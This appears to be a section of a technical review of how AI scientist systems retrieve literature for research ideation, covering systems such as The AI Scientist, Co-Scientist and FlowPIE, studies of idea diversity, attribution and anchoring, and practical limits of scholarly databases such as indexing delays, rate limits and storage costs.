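Newer systems often divide the work among several agents and make search available at more than one stage. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), the second version of Sakana AI's system, moved in this direction. It dropped the starting program and let the model query Semantic Scholar while forming an idea, so a search result can now change the proposal as well as rule it out. Once the experiments begin, however, the system chooses its next step mainly from its own code, scores and plots, so a paper that appears or becomes relevant after that point is unlikely to change the project.

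Google's Co-Scientist has more stages. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) ran a version of it alongside four other ways of generating ideas and gave each the same five titles and abstracts. In Co-Scientist, a supervisor turns these papers into a research problem, and the system searches for more literature. It then generates hypotheses, criticises them, ranks them in a tournament, develops the better ones and reviews the whole process. The later stages receive the retrieved papers as well as the research problem and the hypotheses so far, so a new paper can affect the outcome at several points.

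The other models received the same five papers in different ways. ResearchAgent received one as the core paper and four as references. Agent Laboratory, which simulates a research group, received them as a short literature review for a "postdoc" and a "PhD student" to discuss. The AI Scientist began with all five and could search for more. Simple prompting included all five in a single request. Two systems with identical literature may therefore produce different ideas because one starts from a paper that the other treats as background.

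Robin and Kosmos, both introduced in 2025, connect literature search to experimental data. Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, uses search agents to read about a disease and propose treatments. People carry out the laboratory work, another agent analyses the results, and the system uses them to form its next hypotheses. Kosmos starts with a dataset and alternates between analysing it and searching the literature for up to 12 hours, reading about 1,500 papers in a typical run. Its agents share a structured record of their findings. An unexpected measurement can therefore lead to a search that nobody would have thought of at the start.

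Some recent systems combine several of these approaches. *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies* (2026) describes a system in which an agent plans its own literature search and the user picks a paper from the results. Several agents then propose ideas independently, the ideas go through up to three rounds of refinement, and the system keeps the idea that wins a final comparison.

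### Letting good ideas steer the search

Most of these designs choose which papers to give the model by relevance. *FlowPIE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead favours documents that have already led to good ideas. It uses US patents, whose claims state precisely what is new, and links two patents if one cites the other, they share a technical feature or their embeddings are similar enough.

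FlowPIE starts from the patents closest to the topic and follows links to others. At each stop s, it moves to the neighbour s′ with the highest value of

Q(s′|s) + c · P(s′|s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s′|s)).

Q is the average score of the ideas from this route, N(s) counts visits to s, and N(s′|s) counts moves from s to s′. P is the share of attention the route currently gets, and c is a constant set to √2. The first term favours routes whose ideas have scored well, and the second favours less-visited routes.

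At the end of each path, the model writes an idea from the patents along it. A second language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores the idea for novelty and feasibility. For each step on the path, FlowPIE then replaces P with 0.8 × P + 0.2 × score and rescales the values to add up to 1. It also reduces the score for steps further from the end of the path, but the following example leaves this reduction out.

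Suppose two patents each start with P = 0.5. An idea from the first scores 0.9, which raises that patent's P to 0.58, or 0.54 after rescaling. An idea from the second then scores 0.4, which leaves the two P values at about 0.54 and 0.46. With one visit to each, the formula gives 0.9 + 0.54 = 1.44 for the first patent and 0.4 + 0.46 = 0.86 for the second, so the next path goes through the first.

Once the scores settle, FlowPIE stops exploring and spends up to 20 rounds combining pairs of ideas, keeping the high scorers, and altering some by adding patents from a distant, unconnected part of the graph. *Chain of Ideas* includes a sample proposal, which its system generated in 2024, for nearly the same approach, with multiple agents improving research ideas through selection, crossover and mutation. The system had predicted a direction that researchers later took, though the two works aren't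 fully independent because Wang, Wang and colleagues cite *Chain of Ideas*.

The main experiments used GPT-4o-mini, released in July 2024, with 16,050 patents published more than a year later, between October and December 2025. But the US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after its earliest filing date, so a patent document from late 2025 typically describes an invention from early 2024 or before. In a fast-moving field, a system that reads only patents could therefore be well behind current research even if its database is up to date.

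The scoring model, DeepSeek-V3.2, can also steer the search towards stale ideas. It has its own training cutoff and appears to judge novelty without looking anything up. If a recent paper is missing from its training data, it may give a high score to an idea that duplicates the paper, and FlowPIE will then spend more time on the patents that led to that idea.

### Freshness, cost and failed searches

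How current a system is depends at least as much on its index as on its algorithm. The table lists the literature each team used in its published experiments, but any of these algorithms could use a newer source.

| System | Literature | Searches | If the search misses a recent paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | Semantic Scholar, live | Up to 10 per idea | A duplicate passes as new |
| Si and colleagues' agent | Semantic Scholar, live | About 6 per topic | None of the 4,000 ideas can use it |
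| SciMON | Stored papers from before 2021 | 1 per draft | The loop stops too early |
| ResearchAgent | Stored papers, mainly from 2023 | 1 set per core paper | Reviewers are unlikely to notice |
| Nova | arXiv papers to August 2024 | About 195 plans per starting paper | A later plan may still find it |
| Chain of Ideas | Semantic Scholar, live | About 15 steps per topic, plus novelty checks | The chain may end with older work |
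| FlowPIE | Stored patents to December 2025 | 1 path per idea | No path can include it |

The figure for Nova assumes one plan per idea in each round (15 + 45 + 135). Chain of Ideas has three anchor papers and up to four further papers for each.

Searching more doesn't necessarily make a system more current. Even with 195 plans, Nova can't find anything newer than its index, while a system that queries a live database only six times might. Repeated searching mainly protects against a bad query, because the system can use a later draft or plan to find papers it missed the first time.

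The number of model calls also varies widely. The AI Scientist makes at most 13 per idea, three to write it and ten to check it. Nova writes about 1,950 short ideas for each starting paper, then discards most of them. Si and colleagues' agent generates 4,000 ideas, then makes about 500 comparisons to rank the roughly 200 that remain.

These calls still cost little compared with the research that follows. Wang, Wang and colleagues ran five ideation systems on GPT-4o-mini and reported costs of 2.8 to 6.1 cents per idea. *Chain of Ideas* reports a minimum of 50 cents per idea with the larger GPT-4o, including an experiment plan. The AI Scientist's papers cost about $10–15 each in 2024, mostly for coding and writing, and its experiments were tiny. At those prices, dozens of extra searches would be worth paying for if they prevented one stale project.

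A failed search is most dangerous when a system is filtering ideas for novelty, because a search for a new idea also finds no match. Lu and colleagues instruct the model to call an idea novel if it has searched sufficiently and found no significant overlap, but a badly worded query or a gap in the index can also produce that result. SciMON has the same weakness because its loop ends when the list of similar papers is empty.

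When a search before ideation fails, the model usually still writes a proposal from its training knowledge, and that proposal may look no different from one based on current papers. Developers can reduce this risk by having the software record the date of the newest relevant paper in the input and stop if that date is too old or the search returned an error. Before each session, they can also run a test query for a recent paper that they know the search should find. If the search misses that paper, its failure to find a competing idea is little evidence that the proposed idea is new.

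## Does retrieval make ideas better, newer or more varied?

Retrieval clearly changes which ideas a model proposes. It can make a collection of ideas more varied if the system keeps changing which papers it retrieves, but it has little measurable effect on how good the ideas are. It is harder to say whether retrieval makes ideas newer, because researchers have mostly measured other things.

The effect of retrieval is hard to isolate, partly because most ideation systems combine literature search with planning, criticism and ranking. *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies* reports more diverse and novel ideas than earlier systems produced, but its system uses both planned searches and a team of agents, and either could explain the gain. Nova's ablation came closer to isolating the effect, and in it retrieval alone produced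 more unique new ideas. Wang and colleagues ran a much larger test in October 2026, keeping the prompt, topic and model fixed and changing only the papers.

### One prompt, six conditions

The 15 topics were broad areas of machine learning, such as optimization and learning theory. The papers all first appeared on arXiv between 1 January and 23 July 2026, and the models were given only their titles and abstracts. Each of five retrieval strategies was used to choose sets of eight papers.

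| Strategy | How it chooses eight papers |
|---|---|
| Similarity | Random draw from the 100 papers closest to the topic |
| Citations | Random draw from the 100 most-cited papers on the topic |
| Entities | Papers close to the topic, papers that share scientific terms with them, and papers often cited alongside them |
| Core paper | One paper on the topic and up to seven of its references, topped up with similar papers |
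| Chain | Two short chains of papers linked by citations, topped up the same way |

In a sixth condition, the model received only the topic. Each strategy supplied ten sets per topic, and each model wrote five ideas from each set. With the topic alone, each model also wrote 50 ideas per topic, for a total of 45,000 ideas across six conditions, 15 topics and ten open-weight models.

The main results come from the 18,000 ideas written by four models released in 2025. Those models can't have been trained on the 2026 papers, although their training data may have included earlier work on some of the same concepts.

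### Narrower within a set, wider across sets

Wang and colleagues embedded every idea and measured diversity as the average cosine distance between pairs:

diversity = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(yᵢ, yⱼ)),

where N is the number of ideas and the sum covers each pair once. Three ideas with pairwise similarities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 have distances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, so their diversity is 0.4.

Within-set diversity measures how much the five ideas that a model wrote from the same eight papers differ from each other. Overall diversity measures how much all 50 ideas for a topic differ. Those 50 ideas form 1,225 pairs, and only 100 of the pairs come from the same set.

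All five strategies lowered within-set diversity, by 5.6% to 17.9% compared with giving the model only the topic. Four of them raised overall diversity by 10.2% to 18.1%, while the chain strategy lowered it by 0.8%. The chain strategy's ten sets resembled one another more than those of any other strategy, so switching between sets made little difference.

In the cache example, a model given paper B every time would probably write fifty variations on compression. If some prompts contained B and others the paper on how layers use their cache, the ideas would vary more overall, even though each group of five stayed close to its own papers.

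The overall gain may overstate the benefit of retrieval, for two reasons. First, ideas that borrow vocabulary from different papers will have different embeddings, even if their methods are much the same. Second, the topics were so broad that eight papers also picked out a subfield. A list of subfield names might have spread the ideas just as widely, but the experiment had no such control.

The study also had no condition with older papers, which is its most important gap for a question about staleness. Every paper in the pool was new to the 2025 models, so the comparison shows the effect of adding literature but can't isolate the effect of that literature being current.

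### Judged quality hardly moves

GPT-5.6 Sol scored a sample of the ideas from 1 to 10 for validity, feasibility, significance and clarity. The average was 5.83 without literature and between 5.72 and 5.91 with it, depending on the strategy. With literature, significance rose from 7.05 to between 7.13 and 7.29, while feasibility fell from 6.06 to between 5.47 and 5.84. Perhaps recent papers lead models to propose more ambitious plans that are harder to carry out.

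The effects also varied by topic, which the averages don't show. For applications in the natural and cognitive sciences, all five strategies improved quality and reduced overall diversity. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, all five reduced quality and increased overall diversity, and feasibility dropped by 0.80 to 1.25 points. A developer can't assume that a retrieval strategy tuned on one field will work in another.

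The judge's scores agreed only weakly with human ratings. Three PhD students rated 20 of the ideas, and the Spearman correlation between their average quality ratings and the judge's was 0.307, where 1 means two rankings match and around 0 means they are unrelated. With only 20 ideas, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.16 to 0.66. The students didn't agree closely with one another either; the average correlation between pairs of students was 0.501.

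A better judge might still miss the benefit retrieval is supposed to bring, because the quality prompt contains only the research area and the idea, not recent papers. In the cache example, a judge that had never encountered compression could give a high score to a clear, feasible plan to save 5% more memory than rule R. The score would then be the same whether the idea was current or a year out of date.

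Novelty scores come closer to testing whether ideas are current. A local score compares each idea with the eight papers in its prompt, so it doesn't measure novelty against the rest of the literature and doesn't exist for the topic-only condition. For a global score, GPT-5.6 Luna searched the web for related papers and rated the idea from 1 (an existing paper already contains essentially the same contribution) to 5 (nothing close exists). Retrieval changed the average global score only modestly. The two scores can also rank strategies differently. On representation and transfer learning, the citation strategy scored higher than the chain strategy on local novelty, 3.19 to 2.80, but lower on global novelty, 1.75 to 2.50. The global scores cover only one idea per model, topic and condition, so differences for a single topic are rough.

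### Tracing an idea to its papers

Wang and colleagues used leave-one-out attribution to find out which papers had shaped an idea. They removed one paper from the prompt and ran the finished idea back through the model that had written it. If the model's predictions for each next token barely changed, the missing paper had little influence on the idea.

Let πⱼ be the model's probabilities for the token at position j with all eight papers in the prompt, and let πⱼ⁻ᵏ be its probabilities with paper k removed. Every idea had four parts: motivation, core idea, approach and validation plan. Paper k's score for part c is

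A(k, c) = (1 / |T_c|) × Σ JS(πⱼ, πⱼ⁻ᵏ),

where T_c is the set of token positions in that part, |T_c| is their number, and the sum runs over them. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions P and Q are by comparing each with their average, M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M).

JS is zero when P and Q are identical, meaning that paper B did not change the model's probabilities for the next word. Suppose an idea reads "we shrink the cache by" and only two words could come next. With B in the prompt, "compressing" has a probability of 0.8 and "deleting" 0.2. Without B, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. The average distribution is 0.6 and 0.4, and JS is about 0.086.

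A paper's score is the average over the whole part, and its share is that score divided by the total for all eight papers. If B scores 0.06 for the core idea, A scores 0.02 and the other six score 0.02 in total, B has a share of 60% and is the leading paper for that part.

One or two papers led all four parts in 79.3% of ideas, compared with about 10% if each part's leading paper were picked at random from the eight. A single paper led all four parts in 39.5% of ideas. When a model wrote two ideas from the same set of papers, the same paper led a given part in 38.7% to 43.2% of pairs, against 12.5% by chance. Groups of ideas that drew on more varied papers for their core idea were also more diverse (r = 0.70), but nobody has yet tested whether forcing a model to use other papers would make its ideas more diverse.

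Five proposals by Gemma 4 are an example. The first two papers in its prompt were on LangFlow, a language model that generates text by gradually refining noise, and TraceRouter, a method for blocking the pathways inside a model that carry harmful content. TraceRouter was the leading paper for the core idea in four of the five proposals. One of those four suggested blocking pathways in models like LangFlow. TraceRouter was the leading paper for that proposal's core idea (a 67.6% share) and approach (60.1%), while LangFlow led for the motivation and validation plan.

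Both papers appeared about a year or more after Gemma 4's training cutoff, so retrieval made this idea newer in the sense that it builds on work the model didn't see in training. But the idea is close to a simple combination of the two abstracts, and anyone who read both could easily think of it.

### The first paper has an outsized influence

LangFlow and TraceRouter may have been influential partly because they came first. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the same eight papers, whichever one came first received 21.7% to 34.5% of the attribution, depending on the model. The next most influential position received 12.5% to 16.4%, compared with 12.5% under an equal split. Longer abstracts also had more influence, and a doubling in length added about 4.6 percentage points. Relevance to the topic showed no clear effect of its own.

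Many systems sort papers before putting them in the prompt, and the order they use can make the resulting ideas less current. The citation strategy puts the most-cited paper first, which will often be an older one. The chain strategy sorts papers from oldest to newest, so the oldest comes first, in the most influential position. Putting the newest relevant paper first, or shuffling the order for each draft, would take no extra effort.

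The attribution formula limits what the scores can measure. If two papers report the same result, both get low scores, because the other still supplies it when one is removed. The shares always add up to 100%, so they measure each paper's influence relative to the other papers, not how much the literature mattered overall. A paper can have a 70% share in an idea that came mostly from the model's weights.

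Attribution shares are still useful for checking a model's account of its sources. GLM-4 proposed an idea built on a method called Indra representations, and the paper introducing that method had an attribution share of 82.7%. When asked for its sources, the model listed three other papers. For about 78% of all the ideas tested this way, the sources that the model named after writing included the paper with the highest share. A system that records only the papers a model cites will therefore sometimes miss the one that contributed most to the idea.

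### Newer and stronger models

Whether retrieval makes ideas more varied depends on the model. Wang and colleagues gave the same papers to a 2026 successor of each 2025 model. The newer models repeated themselves less when given only a topic, which raised overall diversity without literature by 0.027. Diversity with literature hardly changed, so retrieval's average effect on diversity fell from +0.015 to −0.015.

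Quality changed in the opposite direction. The judge scored the newer models' ideas lower in both conditions, by 0.343 points with only a topic and by about 0.094 with retrieved literature, so retrieval's score relative to the topic-only condition rose by 0.249. The rise was about 0.4 for Qwen and GLM but almost zero for Gemma. Its size is less certain than its direction, because this comparison puts retrieval 0.169 points behind the topic-only condition in 2025, whereas the quality scores given for the individual strategies imply a gap of no more than about 0.07.

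Three closed models provide another check. The figures with papers in this table are averages over the five strategies.

| Model | Quality, topic only | Quality, with papers | Overall diversity, topic only | Overall diversity, with papers | Global novelty, topic only | Global novelty, with papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.17 | 7.05 | 0.273 | 0.308 | 2.67 | 2.73 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 6.33 | 6.13 | 0.314 | 0.357 | 2.33 | 2.40 |
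| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.25 | 6.24 | 0.347 | 0.345 | 2.20 | 2.41 |

Papers didn't improve the judged quality of any of the three models' ideas, so the growing advantage among open-weight models may not extend to stronger ones. Global novelty rose slightly for all three, but each topic-only novelty score is based on just 15 ideas, so a rise of 0.06 could easily be chance.

Varying the papers is still necessary when a model reasons before it answers. With reasoning switched on, the average quality of ideas from the four 2026 open-weight models rose from 5.71 to 6.04. But retrieval still cut within-set diversity by 17.1% to 24.5%, and four of the strategies raised overall diversity by only 2.5% to 5.9%.

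### How far ideas move from their starting papers

Anchoring is a model's tendency to stay close to the papers it starts from. Tang and Yang measured it on a larger scale in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, using 219,655 ideas from 155 research areas in 12 fields. They tested five methods, from simple prompting to Co-Scientist, and each started from five related papers published in 2020–2025. All but simple prompting could then search a stored copy of Semantic Scholar, limited to papers available at the time.

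They averaged the embeddings of the five starting papers and measured each idea's cosine distance from that average. For comparison, they measured the same distance for later human papers that cited at least one of the five. They also extracted keywords from the ideas and counted how many of the field's most common keywords from the following year appeared among them.

| Method | Could search | Distance from starting papers | Next year's common keywords covered |
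|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompting | No | 0.265 | 33.1% |
| ResearchAgent | Yes | 0.313 | 23.4% |
| The AI Scientist | Yes | 0.320 | 32.8% |
| Co-Scientist | Yes | 0.328 | 28.2% |
| Agent Laboratory | Yes | 0.382 | 25.0% |

The human papers had an average distance of 0.410 and covered 36.5% of the keywords. The systems that could search produced ideas further from their starting papers than simple prompting did, but they covered no more of the next year's keywords. Searching may not account for all of the extra distance, because these systems also criticise and revise their ideas. The keyword measure is also a loose test of currency, because a field's most common keywords next year will include many that are common now, and a model can produce those from its weights.

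The comparison with human papers is somewhat biased against the AI systems, because a human paper may cite one of the five starting papers in passing while building on forty others, and so would lie further away. This bias matters less for another of Tang and Yang's results, that only 10.5% of the ideas had a research question absent from the starting papers, while 90.4% introduced a new method. In the cache example, a system like this would probably read paper C and propose a better way to measure how layers use their cache. It would be less likely to propose testing whether the pattern holds for computer code, which is the question the paper opened up.

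Every method in this study started from papers, so the study can't show whether the models would have been less narrow without them. There is some evidence that models can be less narrow without papers. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models the background and central puzzle of published preprints, without retrieval, and asked for hypotheses. The reasoning models' hypotheses were about as varied as those of the human authors. Hypotheses from older-style chat models, which answer without reasoning first, were much more alike.

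Human authors occasionally predict that an expected effect doesn't exist, in 0.8% of the papers, but every model still did this much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had made such a prediction, no model did. Bao and colleagues found the same shortage in research agents with live web search, and when they added the papers' introductions to the prompt. More literature evidently doesn't supply every kind of idea, perhaps because journals publish so few findings of no effect.

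### Reading papers or following a better procedure?

Component tests could show how much of an ideation system's success comes from the literature and how much from later steps. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026) built a system called CAR for this purpose. CAR retrieves up to 20 papers on a topic and extracts their problems, methods and results into a knowledge graph. It then develops an idea over several rounds using four set operations, such as linking two unconnected concepts through a new one.

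They tested it on 40 topics with two models. For each idea, they searched for related papers, and three model judges rated from 0 to 10 how much of the method earlier work had applied to the same task. Methodological novelty is 10 minus that rating.

| Version | Literature | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | None | 5.36 | 4.87 |
| The AI Scientist's ideation stage | None | 5.81 | 6.16 |
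| CAR cut down to one step | CAR's papers | 6.23 | 6.38 |
| CAR, free-form revision without the four operations | CAR's papers | 6.65 | 6.36 |
| Full CAR | CAR's papers | 6.63 | 6.74 |

The full CAR system scored about 0.4 points higher than the one-step version with either model. No difference between full CAR and its reduced versions was statistically significant after correction for the nine comparisons made with each model. The four operations leave a useful record of how an idea developed, but there is no firm evidence that they make it more novel.

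The jump from the single prompt to one-step CAR is larger, at 0.87 and 1.51 points, but it may not be due to the papers, because the two versions also use different prompts and formats. The two methods without literature differ by 0.45 and 1.29 points, so the wording of the request matters a great deal. Yu and colleagues never ran CAR without its papers, which would have shown how much the papers contribute.

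They did go further than most by running experiments on some of the ideas. On eight machine learning tasks, they had the same software implement ideas from CAR and The AI Scientist-v2. CAR won 75.0% of its comparisons with other AI methods, and The AI Scientist-v2 won 56.2% of its own. Judges had rated CAR's ideas for the 40 topics as less feasible. The ideas tested in the experiments were different, so the results don't prove the judges wrong, but they are another reason not to read much into small differences in judged feasibility.

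### Currency against anchoring

Once a post-cutoff paper is in the prompt, the model tends to write about that paper. This creates a trade-off between currency and variety.

Under the similarity strategy, each of the top hundred papers appears in about 8% of sets, so the chance that a particular paper is missing from all ten sets is roughly 0.92¹⁰, or 43%. If the missing paper is the one on cache compression, the model may write all 50 ideas without any sign that rule R is out of date. Putting the paper in every set would fix the baseline but pull many of the ideas towards compression. Some of those ideas may soon be duplicates, because other groups that have just read the paper are probably working on the same follow-ups.

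A system could try to keep ideas both varied and current by using papers in two separate steps. It would write first drafts from varied sets of papers, then check every draft against the same short list of the newest methods and baselines, revising only where needed. The second step could still make the drafts more like the listed papers, and none of these experiments tested such a design.

None of these studies measured the share of ideas that duplicate a paper published after the model's training cutoff, with and without retrieval, which would be the most direct measure of success. *Can Large Language Models Unlock Novel Scientific Research Ideas?* (Kumar, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) had earlier compared ideas generated with and without additional background knowledge, but it also relied on novelty ratings.

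Wang and colleagues may already have most of the data. The judge scored 900 ideas for global novelty, and for each one it had to list the closest papers it found and mark any that already contained substantially the same contribution. A rough first estimate would come from counting the marked papers that appeared after each model's cutoff, separately for the 150 topic-only ideas and the 750 written with literature. With samples of this size, a fall in duplicates from 20% to 10% would stand out, but a fall from 10% to 5% would be hard to distinguish from chance.

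## What limits live access to scholarly databases?

Live access lets a model use papers published after its training cutoff, but only if a database has indexed them, ranks them highly enough and can supply their text. Paper B, the June paper on compression in the cache example, shows where a system can miss a new paper.

### From submission to index

Suppose paper B's authors submit it to arXiv on Friday 12 June 2026 at 15:00 Eastern time. Under the schedule in *Availability of submissions*, arXiv announces new papers from Sunday to Thursday, and papers submitted between Friday afternoon and Monday afternoon are announced on Monday at 20:00. Paper B therefore appears 77 hours after submission. Authors who submit just before a deadline wait only six hours, but arXiv's moderators can hold a paper for longer.

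A database then has to index the paper. Dimensions, a commercial database, adds new records about two to three days after they are deposited in a registry such as Crossref or in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, according to its page *How often is the data updated?*. OpenAlex, a free database, continuously updates its API, the interface through which other software queries it, but some papers may still arrive late. In a user forum thread, *Questions on snapshot variance and ID drops*, one participant estimated that OpenAlex's records for leading journals run about two months behind, and slightly longer for a few publishers such as IEEE. The estimate is unofficial, but a system that needs recent journal articles should test for such a lag.

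Stored copies add another delay. According to OpenAlex's *Snapshot*, a free download of the whole database comes out on the second Wednesday of January, April, July and October. A paper that just misses the release of 14 October 2026 won't be in the free copy until 13 January 2027, 91 days later. On 5 December, the October copy will be 52 days old and will lack roughly 70,000 arXiv submissions. Paying subscribers get a new copy every day.

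As of September 2026, the download contained about 476 million works, while the live API searched about 327 million by default. A developer who switches from the stored copy to the API gains recent papers but loses almost a third of the records unless they ask for the rest. Some records also have no abstract, partly because publishers restrict them. For those records, a system that embeds titles and abstracts has only the title, and a title like paper C's might not mention memory at all.

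### From index to input

A new paper has few citations and may use terms that weren't in the model's training data, so an ordinary search can rank it too low. An AI scientist system can instead list recent papers and rank them itself, using any measure of relevance. According to *New Features and Usage-Based Pricing*, OpenAlex charges a tenth as much for listing works that match a filter, such as a topic, as for a search. Each call can return 100 works, so listing 10,000 papers costs about one cent. OpenAlex is also testing a semantic search that accepts a whole abstract as the query, which would let a system search with its draft idea.

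A system may also be able to retrieve a paper's abstract but not its full text. OpenAlex hosts files for 60 million open-access works, about one in eight of the works it lists, and charges one cent per download. Paper B is on arXiv, so its full text is available. If it had appeared only in a subscription journal, the system might have had to rely on the abstract, which would probably include the memory saving but not the failed attempts or experimental settings.

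Even after a system downloads a paper, the model's input has limited space for it. Dozens of full papers may fit, but *Deep Research in the Era of Agentic AI*, by Jaradeh and Auer, cites work in which performance fell once inputs exceeded 32,000 tokens, or about two papers. Current models probably handle long inputs better. Reading papers separately and passing on only the relevant passages is still the more cautious approach, though it may omit something that later turns out to matter.

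### Request limits and AI traffic

Database operators limit how often software can send queries, and demand from AI agents has made those limits harder to work within. The arXiv figures below come from UA Libraries Research Data Services, the Semantic Scholar figures from *Semantic Scholar API*, and the OpenAlex figures from its *Authentication & Pricing*. The last column applies the figures to a novelty filter like The AI Scientist's, checking 50 ideas with up to ten searches each.

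| Database | Limit | 500 searches |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | One request every 3 seconds | At least 25 minutes |
| Semantic Scholar | One request a second with a new key | At least 8 minutes |
| OpenAlex | 1,000 free searches a day with a key | Half the daily allowance |

These waits are short compared with the experiments that follow. But if a hundred agents shared one connection, each could query Semantic Scholar only once every 100 seconds and arXiv once every five minutes. Semantic Scholar also allows queries without an API key, but everyone without a key shares a limit of 1,000 queries a second, and Semantic Scholar may slow these queries further when demand is high.

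Staying within the published limits also doesn't guarantee service. Sethupathi (2026) reported that arXiv had begun refusing requests from a literature review agent around 25 February, although each copy of the agent waited three to four seconds between requests. Several copies ran at once, so their combined rate may have been too high. On 14 May, Maltzan (2026, *Quick Update on API Usage and Rate Limits*) announced that very high use was straining arXiv's servers and that any increase in the limits would have to wait. By early June, arXiv was refusing a user who waited five minutes between requests. Maltzan (2026, *Rate limit issue*) attributed several days of slow responses and premature refusals to a rise in traffic. arXiv's staff fixed the remaining problem, a second, system-wide limit, on 5 June. A novelty check in early June could therefore have returned nothing even if the agent was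 working correctly.

OpenAlex responded to similar growth by charging. In *API keys required starting Feb 13 (and some new endpoints!)*, Priem (2026) put its traffic at 1.5 billion calls a month. Each user with a free key now gets $1 of free use a day, enough for 1,000 searches or 100 full-text files, and pays beyond that. The data remains free to download. The charges are trivial for a single research project, and a paid service may be more dependable than an overloaded free one.

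### Choosing between a stored copy and live search

Live search is more current, but a stored copy of the database makes an experiment much easier to repeat. If two runs of an AI scientist system use the same copy, a difference in their ideas can't come from a change in the database. With live search, new papers, new citations and changes to the ranking can change the results from one day to the next. Jaradeh and Auer recommend logging each query and a stable identifier for every source. To repeat an ideation run exactly, the developer would also need to save the text the model received, since authors can revise a preprint.

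A local copy has no request limits, but it requires substantial storage and computing hardware. OpenAlex's download is about 745 gigabytes compressed and several terabytes unpacked. Searching it by meaning also requires embeddings. In *PaperSearchQA* (2026), a study of how to train models to search papers, the embedding index for 16 million PubMed abstracts took 93 gigabytes and needed two large GPUs. At the same rate, an index of all 476 million OpenAlex works would take about 2.8 terabytes. A keyword index of the PubMed abstracts took only 2.6 gigabytes, and its results were within two percentage points of the embedding index's in every experiment.

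Processing papers in advance can make a stored copy more efficient to use. *ScholarStack* (2026), from a team at Alibaba's DAMO Academy, uses a language model to extract statements from each paper once, along with the conditions under which they hold and the sentences that support them. It then groups related methods and writes summaries across papers. Later tasks reuse these records instead of rereading every paper, so each query needs fewer tokens. The team found the largest gains in quality on tasks that drew on several papers. Extraction errors also carry over into every later task, so the system records whether each statement has passed a check against its source.

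A developer can inspect a stored collection and remove unsuitable material before any model reads it, while an agent with open web access may pick up a press release or blog post. For most AI scientist systems, it is sensible to store the older literature and search live for everything since the copy's date. arXiv's *Bulk Access Overview* similarly recommends bulk downloads for most of the collection and direct retrieval for new papers. The live search should start a few months before the copy's date, because late indexing leaves gaps in the copy's most recent period.

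### Systems built to search papers

Some systems specialise in answering questions from the literature. OpenScholar retrieves relevant text and writes a synthesis with citations, while PaperQA2 assesses the relevance of each piece of evidence before answering. Both can work with large collections of full papers. Asta searches the Semantic Scholar database, and both are run by the non-profit institute Ai2.

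In OpenScholar and PaperQA2, developers control the search largely through prompts, fixed procedures or training on examples. *PaperSearchQA* instead uses reinforcement learning, so the model learns for itself how to search. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to write questions from PubMed abstracts, each with one short answer, such as which gene is mutated in sickle cell anaemia (HBB). They produced 54,907 training questions and 5,000 test questions for about $600 in total.

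1. The model reads a question, reasons in writing and puts a search query between special markers.
2. The software pauses the model, retrieves the top-ranked abstracts and adds them to its input.
3. The model continues, and either searches again or gives an answer.
4. A simple program gives a reward of 1 if the answer exactly matches the correct one or a listed synonym, and 0 otherwise.
5. The training procedure adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

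Formally, training looks for weights θ that maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref),

where x is a question, y is the model's attempt and r is the reward. The second term is a penalty for moving too far from the original model, π_ref. KL measures the distance between the two models' output probabilities, and β sets the size of the penalty.

The procedure compares several attempts at the same question. If one of four attempts succeeds, the average reward is 0.25, so the successful attempt is 0.75 above average and the others are 0.25 below. Training then makes the successful attempt more likely and the others less likely. The weight updates exclude the retrieved abstracts because the model didn't write them and shouldn't learn to imitate them.

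The researchers trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion weights. Each run took about 30 hours on eight GPUs. BioASQ, the second test in the table, has 1,609 biomedical questions written by people. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Method | 3B, PaperSearchQA | 3B, BioASQ | 7B, PaperSearchQA | 7B, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, no search | 20.3 | 16.5 | 29.7 | 23.4 |
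| RAG | 32.0 | 30.0 | 36.5 | 29.7 |
| PaperQA2 | 32.4 | 33.1 | 37.1 | 32.8 |
| Trained to search | 41.6 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 44.8 |

Training clearly helped. The larger model scored 14.5 points higher with it than with ordinary RAG on the first test and 15.1 points higher on the second (the paper's text gives 9.3 for the second, which doesn't match its scores). PaperQA2's scores here are a poor guide to its best performance, because it ran on the same small models and searched only abstracts.

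The trained models gained about 20 points over reasoning without search at the smaller size and 21 at the larger. The researchers conclude that the larger model did better because it had more parametric knowledge, not because it searched better.

The trained model also did better when questions kept the abstract's phrasing, scoring 57.2% on those and 44.9% on questions that GPT-4.1 had reworded. An AI scientist system looking for a paper published after its training cutoff usually has to search without that phrasing, since it can't know the method's name.

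As training went on, the models increasingly followed one routine of picking out keywords, searching and answering almost immediately. That works when a single abstract contains the answer, but a system looking for a research opening has to compare papers and follow up on unexpected findings. The reward also ignores dates, so a model that found an outdated answer would receive the full reward if the question came from an old abstract.

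The models often searched to verify answers they already had, a learned habit that would help guard against staleness. The researchers suggest that better systems should search only when they aren't confident, but this would be a mistake for research ideas, because a model can be fully confident in a method that newer work has superseded. A developer could strengthen the habit of verifying by training on questions whose answers have changed and rewarding only the current answer.

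### Papers that agents can't read

Better searching doesn't help when the software can't access a paper. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Sergey Gusev and David Bernal Neira gave groups of coding agents a research area, a set of papers and permission to find more. The agents chose problems from this literature, used its techniques and extended its results, so they couldn't take up an open problem or build on a useful method that appeared only in a paper they couldn't access.

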